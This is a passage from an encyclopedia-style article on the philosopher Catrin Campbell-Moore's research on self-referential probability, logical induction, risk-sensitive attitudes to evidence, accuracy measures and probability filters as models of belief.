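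This is consistent with her observation that anyone who bets at their own credence in π loses, even if that credence is 1/2. The opponent in her example switches from buying to selling at exactly 1/2. A trader in the market cannot do this, because it has to adjust its orders continuously as the price changes. If it buys below 50 cents and sells above, it must trade almost nothing close to 50 cents, where the inductor's prices end up.

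Garrabrant and colleagues also encountered the problem with deference described in Campbell-Moore's thesis when they considered a reasoner who defers to her own future self. They solve it by letting the reasoner take account of her later credences only with limited precision.

*Logical Induction* cites Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* and a paper by Christiano and his co-authors as related work. It describes them as two ways to formalise the idea that a reasoner who knows something should know that she knows it. Its own theorems follow from its condition on traders and do not use Campbell-Moore's semantics.

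Her semantics would not help a reasoner with limited computation much. All of arithmetic holds in every world of her models, so her agents are certain of every digit of 3.14159… from the start. Her complete set of axioms needs a rule with infinitely many premises, which no computer can apply. A program could use the axioms without that rule, but it would derive only some of their consequences. She offers such a reasoner a standard, consisting of an account of what sentences like π mean and a form of introspection consistent with them, but no procedure for approximating it. Logical inductors are not practical either, since they use computing power inefficiently, do not make decisions, and may take an extremely long time to reach good credences.

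### Later work and her public views

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines a related problem with introspection, concerning knowledge rather than credence. In a logic by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, anyone who knows something can also come to know that she knows it. In a language with self-referential sentences, this principle helps to satisfy the conditions of Löb's theorem, which says that a system that proves "if I know this, it is true" about a statement also proves the statement. Hintikka's logic takes knowledge to imply truth in every case, so in such a language it would prove everything, including falsehoods. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply Campbell-Moore's own results to AI.

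Campbell-Moore does not appear to have made any public statement about AI risk, AI governance, or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Her staff profile at the University of Bristol describes her field as formal epistemology and logic and does not mention AI. Her attendance at three meetings does not show what she thinks about these questions.

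## Research at Bristol and its collaborators

Since moving to Bristol, Campbell-Moore has written more about rational belief than about truth and paradox. In her thesis she had asked what someone in Alice's position should believe, and this question became the subject of her Leverhulme project. Her other papers from this period, many of them written with other philosophers, are about attitudes to risk, ways of measuring accuracy, and mathematical models of belief.

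### Undermining scenarios

No precise credence is stable for Alice, since any credence below 1/2 that she will be promoted recommends 1, and any other recommends 0.

*Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021), a chapter in a collection that Johannes Stern co-edited, returns to the supervaluational approach of Campbell-Moore's thesis. She looks for a state of belief that does not undermine itself and is indeterminate in the way that the truth of the liar sentence is under that approach.

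For Alice, this state is the set containing just 0 and 1. A set passes the test if it stays the same when each credence in it is replaced with the one that would be best if Alice had the original credence. In this set, 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0, so the set stays the same. No other set passes. A set containing 0.3 and 0.8 turns into the set of 0 and 1, and so does the set of all credences from 0 to 1, because 0.5, for instance, is never the best credence to have.

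On this reading, Alice has one of the two credences, but it is indeterminate which. Only what the two have in common is determinately true of her. She is determinately certain either that she will get the promotion or that she won't, but she is not determinately certain that she will.

Campbell-Moore's other chapter on the subject is "Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations", which the University of Bristol dates to 23 April 2026. In an epistemic dilemma, someone is irrational whatever she believes. Alice seems to be in one if rationality requires a credence that still looks best once she has it. The last phrase of the title suggests avoiding the dilemma by holding her only to recommendations that every member of the set supports. The members 0 and 1 both support avoiding a credence of 0.5, but they support different extremes.

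The proposal works better for the sentence π than for Alice. One can accept that it is indeterminate whether π is true, but Alice's boss will either promote her or not. If the boss has a definite policy for people with indeterminate credence, and Alice knows the policy, she can work out what will happen and has conclusive reason to be certain of it.

Miriam Bowen gives a different answer in her Leeds doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021), where she argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about sentences like π. Bowen came to the subject during a master's degree at Bristol, and in her acknowledgements she thanks Campbell-Moore for introducing her to it. Both philosophers use imprecise probability, but they interpret it differently. For Bowen, the set of probability functions represents suspended judgment, a determinate attitude in which Alice has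 decided to leave the question open.

Bowen recognises that this invites a revenge problem, a new paradox built out of the solution to the old one. Suppose the boss will promote Alice if her credence is below 1/2 or if she suspends judgment. If she suspends judgment, she can see that she will get the promotion, so she should be certain of it, and then she won't get it. Bowen responds to revenge cases by arguing that a rational agent can have indeterminate attitudes, which brings her close to Campbell-Moore's position. If indeterminate attitudes are needed in the end, it is fair to ask why Alice should not have one from the start. Bowen would presumably reply that suspending judgment is a familiar attitude, and that the ordinary case requires nothing more unusual.

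### Risk and free evidence

Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow, a philosopher at Oxford, asked whether it can be rational to refuse free, relevant evidence that one is sure to interpret correctly. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximise expected utility should never refuse such evidence if it might change their choice. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

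Many people care about risk in a way that expected utility theory does not allow. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that permits this. In her theory, an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. Campbell-Moore and Salow mostly use r(p) = p². If money measures value, an even chance of $10 is worth only $2.50 to the agent, so she prefers a sure $5.

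Their example is a lottery with 100 tickets. The agent holds one ticket and chooses between a safe and a risky set of prizes, in a good case and a bad one.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good case, safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Good case, risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $990.10 |
| Bad case, safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $12.10 |
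| Bad case, risky | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $20 |

She prefers the safe option in the good case and the risky one in the bad case. Many people share these preferences, which are named after the economist Maurice Allais. Expected utility theory rules them out, because tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options and so should make no difference.

Now suppose that in the good case she can find out, before choosing, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky option offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000. This is worth about $1,653 to her, so she will take it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to taking the risky option, which she currently values at $9.90 less than the safe one, so she would rather not find out.

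Buchak accepted this result but distinguished two kinds of rationality. Avoiding evidence might serve the agent's practical goals and still be a failing in someone who wants accurate beliefs. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this defence fails. In Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is part of how she pursues any goal, so it should also affect how she pursues accuracy.

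They consider an agent whose credence in some statement X is 0.65. Free evidence will either raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6, with equal probability. The evidence may mislead her, since it could raise her credence when X is false. If she is neutral about risk, the chance of getting closer to the truth outweighs the chance of being misled. Her expected squared error is 0.2275 without the evidence and 0.225 with it.

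Squared error does not suit an agent with r(p) = p². At a credence of 0.8, she would regard 0.64 as more accurate, and after moving to 0.64 she would prefer 1/2, all without new evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow solve this by dividing the squared error by the credence or by 1 minus the credence, whichever is larger. With this measure, her risk-weighted error is 0.455 if she does not look at the evidence and 0.470 if she does, so she should not look, even if she cares only about accuracy. They prove that such cases exist for every smooth r that gives improvements less weight than their probability. The cases they identify involve evidence that moves the agent's credence only slightly.

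Campbell-Moore and Salow do not say whether to accept this conclusion or give up Buchak's theory, which several philosophers, including Campbell-Moore's Bristol colleague Richard Pettigrew, have criticised on other grounds. The new measure of error adds a difficulty, which Campbell-Moore and Salow credit to a referee. The theory is attractive partly because it separates how someone feels about risk from what she values, but under the new measure, people with different attitudes to risk have to value accuracy differently. Campbell-Moore and Salow's result is also weaker if an action is permissible whenever some rational attitude to risk supports it. Neutrality about risk is surely rational, so looking at the evidence would then always be permissible, though not always required.

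In *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) defend the standard rule, conditionalisation, for such an agent if she sees the evidence anyway. When she learns E, her new credence in X should be her old credence in X given E. But before she learns anything, she will usually prefer a different plan. Suppose r(p) = p², E is as likely as not, and her credence in X is 0.7 given E and 0.8 given not-E. The plan she considers best in advance is to have a credence of 0.75 in X whatever she learns.

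They argue that she should not carry out this plan, because people who are sensitive to risk cannot always follow through on their plans. Before learning about her ticket, the lottery player plans to choose the safe option in the good case and the risky one in the bad case. Once she knows that her ticket is one of the first eleven, the two cases offer the same choice, so she must abandon one of the plans. On their view, she should adopt the credence that looks best when she considers only the possibilities in which E is true, and this is the credence conditionalisation gives. An agent may therefore be right not to look at the evidence, but if she does look, she should take full account of it.

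Two steps in this argument are open to challenge. Defenders of "resolute choice" hold that a rational agent sticks to her plans. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this implausible but do not argue against it in detail. The second step compares credences when only some possibilities count. The obvious formula for this works for r(p) = p² but gives strange results for some other attitudes to risk. In their example, an agent considers whether to accept a bet on a fair coin if an unpredictable friend offers it. The bet wins 2 units or loses 1. Under the obvious formula, she plans to refuse if the offer has probability 1/2 and to accept if it has probability 0.9, although the bet is the same. They correct the formula by making it depend on relative probabilities. This is close to assuming conditionalisation, and they say they are unsure whether the argument is circular for these agents.

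### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy arguments depend on the measure of error, and some natural measures do not work. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and measures error by plain distance from the truth. She expects an error of 0.48 from her own credence but only 0.4 from a credence of 1. By that measure, she should become certain of rain, which is absurd. If she uses squared distance instead, she expects an error of 0.24 from her own credence and more from any other.

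A measure of accuracy is weakly proper if anyone whose credences obey the axioms of probability expects no other credences to be more accurate than her own. It is strictly proper if she expects all others to be less accurate, which also rules out ties. Accuracy arguments for probabilism usually need strict propriety. But the main reason for requiring propriety is that it is incoherent to have one set of credences while expecting another to be better, and this does not rule out ties.

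In *Strict Propriety is Weak*, Campbell-Moore and Levinstein (2021) close the gap with two further assumptions. The first, strict truth-directedness, is that moving a credence closer to the truth always improves its score. The second, additivity, is that the score of a set of credences is the sum of its members' scores, so one can consider each statement separately.

An example with three credences shows why a tie is then impossible. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain cannot expect 0.8 to be just as accurate. By weak propriety, someone with a credence of 0.7 does not expect 0.8 to be better than 0.7. By truth-directedness, moving from 0.7 to 0.8 improves the score if it rains and worsens it if it does not. The person with 0.6 thinks rain less likely, so she gives less weight to the gain and more to the loss, and must expect 0.8 to be strictly worse than 0.7. By weak propriety again, she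 does not expect 0.7 to be better than her own 0.6. She therefore expects 0.8 to be strictly worse than 0.6, and the same reasoning works for any other pair.

Benjamin Levinstein and Campbell-Moore call truth-directedness "non-negotiable" and additivity "very common and plausible". In *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety* (2022), the philosopher Alexander Pruss rejects their description of additivity and shows that the result fails without it. His counterexample is a measure that replaces incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones and then applies squared error. Someone with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain gets the same score as someone with 0.6 and 0.4, so the measure gives the first person no reason to adopt the second person's coherent credences. Moving either credence towards the truth still improves the score, and the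 measure is weakly but not strictly proper.

One could object that Pruss's measure scores a corrected version of the person's credences rather than her actual ones. This seems a fair objection to his example, but it does not show that every reasonable measure is additive. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein have simplified the case for strict propriety, which now depends largely on additivity.

Their work also explains why the papers with Salow measure accuracy for only one statement at a time. In an unpublished paper that Campbell-Moore and Salow cite, Campbell-Moore and Levinstein show that every attitude to risk has a suitable measure for a single credence. Suitable measures for a whole set of credences are much harder to find.

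### Models of belief

The set of probability functions used in imprecise probability usually contains every function that fits the person's judgments. If her only judgment is that rain is more likely than snow, the set contains every function that gives rain a higher probability than snow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion.

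The philosopher Sarah Moss proposed in 2018 that such judgments are themselves beliefs, each with a set of probability functions as its content. A whole state of belief is then a set of these sets. Campbell-Moore examined this framework with Jason Konek. According to their abstract on PhilPeople, the framework is of interest apart from its role in Moss's theory.

Campbell-Moore (2021), in *Probability Filters as a Model of Belief*, proposes that the probability judgments in a belief state should form a mathematical filter. If a judgment belongs to the state, so does every weaker one, so anyone who judges that rain has a probability of at least 0.7 also judges that it has a probability of at least 0.6. The combination of any finite number of judgments in the state also belongs to it. A coherent state contains no judgment that every probability function violates.

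The word "finite" separates filters from sets of probability functions. Suppose someone judges that the probability of heads is above 1/2, and also that it is below 1/2 + 1/n for every positive whole number n. Any finite number of these judgments can be true together. If the strictest is "below 1/2 + 1/1,000", for example, 0.5005 satisfies them all. But no number satisfies the whole infinite collection, since anything above 1/2 exceeds 1/2 + 1/n for a large enough n. The set of probability functions that fit all the judgments is therefore empty, whereas the filter is coherent.

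This state of belief can arise in a simple case. Someone might think a coin is fair but still slightly favour heads. She would accept an even bet on heads and refuse one on tails, but she would accept the bet on tails if it paid even a fraction of a penny more. No single probability function makes all the bets she accepts favourable.

Bets like these are the starting point of a rival model, which the statistician Peter Walley came to prefer because he saw problems with sets of probability functions. It describes a person by the gambles she finds desirable, where a gamble is a gain or loss that depends on how things turn out. A coherent person finds a gamble desirable if it brings a gain whatever happens, but not if it always pays nothing. She also finds positive multiples and sums of desirable gambles desirable. Filters can express all of this, because calling a gamble desirable means that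 its expected value is positive, which is a judgment about probabilities like any other.

*Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026), in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, uses this connection to answer Walley. Some of his criticisms apply only if a person's judgments must include everything that follows from them. A model based on probabilities can avoid those criticisms by requiring only that the judgments include whatever follows from finitely many of them. The remaining choice between the models depends partly on whether judging what is likely is more basic than being willing to bet.

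Sometimes a person knows that one of several gambles is desirable but not which. If she knows that a coin is heavily weighted but not towards which side, she knows that either an even bet on heads or an even bet on tails is desirable. Campbell-Moore's *Results about Sets of Desirable Gamble Sets* (2024), mostly written in 2021, works out the logic of such opinions. Suppose someone thinks that each of two sets contains a desirable gamble. There may be many pairs, with one gamble from each set, that could both be desirable. If every such pair would make some gamble in a third set desirable too, she should conclude that the third set contains a desirable gamble. Campbell-Moore proves that a filter can represent any coherent state of this kind, though in general it has to be a filter on sets of desirable gambles and not on probability functions.

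Gert de Cooman and colleagues independently proved some of the same results. *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation* (2023) extends the approach from gambles to "things" in general and cites both of Campbell-Moore's papers. Jasper De Bock, who works on the same models, does not accept the restriction to finitely many steps and adopts an axiom that allows conclusions from infinitely many sets at once. Campbell-Moore rejects this axiom and tentatively suggests that people may be unable to reason this way. Her position is reasonable for human beings, but it allows a person to hold opinions that could not all be correct together, which is a problem if a state of belief is supposed to describe how things might be.

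Filters could also help with undermining. Suppose Alice's boss adopts a new policy. If Alice's credence that she will get the promotion is 1/2 or below, she will certainly get it. If it is above 1/2, the boss will draw lots so that her chance is halfway between her credence and 1/2. A credence of 0.7 then recommends 0.6, which recommends 0.55, and so on, but 1/2 recommends 1. No precise credence or set of credences is stable. Each credence in a stable set would have to be recommended by another in the set, but tracing these recommendations backwards doubles the distance from 1/2 at every step, until it reaches a credence that nothing in the set recommends. The state "above 1/2 and below 1/2 + 1/n for every n" is stable, however, because if Alice's credence exceeds 1/2 by less than some amount, the recommended credence exceeds 1/2 by less than half that amount.

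Someone with imprecise credences also needs a rule for making decisions, and there are several candidates. Suppose her set contains every credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.7, and she can win or lose £1 on an even bet that it will rain. Her expected result ranges from a loss of 20 pence to a gain of 40 pence. If the rule is to judge a bet by its worst expected result, she should refuse. If the rule is to use the middle of the range, she should accept. A third rule permits any choice that at least one credence in the set supports, so she may do either.

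Campbell-Moore, Konek and Pettigrew turned to the choice of a decision rule in "Choosing How to Choose" (2025), which Academia Europaea's entry *Richard Pettigrew* lists as a 57-page article in *Theory and Decision*. The difficulty is that choosing a rule requires a rule. A modest test is whether a person who follows a rule would use it to choose that same rule. This resembles the requirement that people should not expect other credences to be more accurate than their own, and it has a similar limit, since more than one rule might pass.
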